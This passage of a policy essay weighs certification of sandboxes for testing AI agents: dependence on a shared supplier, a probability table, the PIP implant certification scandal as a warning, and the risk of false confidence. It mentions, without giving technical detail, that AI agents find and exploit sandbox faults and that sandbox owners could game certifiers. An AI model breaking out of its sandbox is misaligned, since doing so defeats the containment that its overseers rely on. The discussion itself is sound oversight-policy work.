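Certification might make the industry more dependent on a few suppliers. If a certificate is expensive, small evaluators may rent a certified sandbox instead of building their own, and a single fault would then affect every laboratory that uses it. This happened without any certificates in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had incidents in Irregular's environments.

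Suppose five laboratories each need a sandbox, and each independently built sandbox has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault.

| | Five separate sandboxes | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one laboratory has a fault | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five have one | 0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Average number of laboratories affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When five laboratories share a design, it is less likely that any of them has a fault but much more likely that all of them do. The average number of laboratories with a fault is the same either way, so neither arrangement would be better if harm simply added up. Sharing lets the laboratories pay together for one very thorough examination, which might cut the chance of a fault from 10% to 2%. But agents from the same family of models tend to try similar things, so once one laboratory's agents find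 a fault, the others' agents may soon find it too.

On balance, a shared supplier is acceptable if the certifier holds it to stricter requirements. The supplier should have to show that its sandbox can withstand a stronger attack than a sandbox with one user, that it keeps customers' runs apart, and that one order can stop all of them. Someone other than the supplier should also provide the outer boundary. If each laboratory ran the supplier's sandbox behind its own network controls, a mistake like Irregular's, which opened the only barrier, would leave those controls in place.

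The same argument applies to certifiers. If one body examined every sandbox with one set of probes, it would miss the same kinds of flaws in all of them. Two competing certifiers would help, although competition would also give each a reason to be more lenient than the other.

### Whether certificates create false confidence

Many sceptics would say that a certificate could be worse than none, because people would trust it, put more dangerous models in the sandbox and stop looking for flaws. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise".

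In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a respected German certifier, had approved the company's quality system for years. It had announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the silicone beforehand. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The certificate covered the manufacturer's procedures, but patients and surgeons naturally took it to cover what was in the implants.

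A sandbox's owner could similarly prepare one good enclosure for the certifier and run its urgent tests in another. Unannounced visits would make this harder, and so would requiring the developer to release a model's key only to an attested configuration. Even if nobody cheats, readers could misunderstand what was certified, because "Certified for Class 2 agents, with no outside connection, until March" will be shortened to "certified" by the time it reaches a press release.

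The objection that certificates could create false confidence would be stronger if operators were cautious now. In 2026 the operators were all wrongly confident in their sandboxes, even though none had a certificate. Certification could add to that confidence if it were badly run, but a well-run scheme would at least have sent someone to test the connection.

Much therefore depends on whether a certifier ever refuses a certificate. Certifiers should publish their refusals, suspensions and withdrawals alongside their passes, with enough detail for a buyer to understand the reasons. If a certifier has examined fifty sandboxes and passed them all, the most likely explanation is that its examinations aren't thorough.
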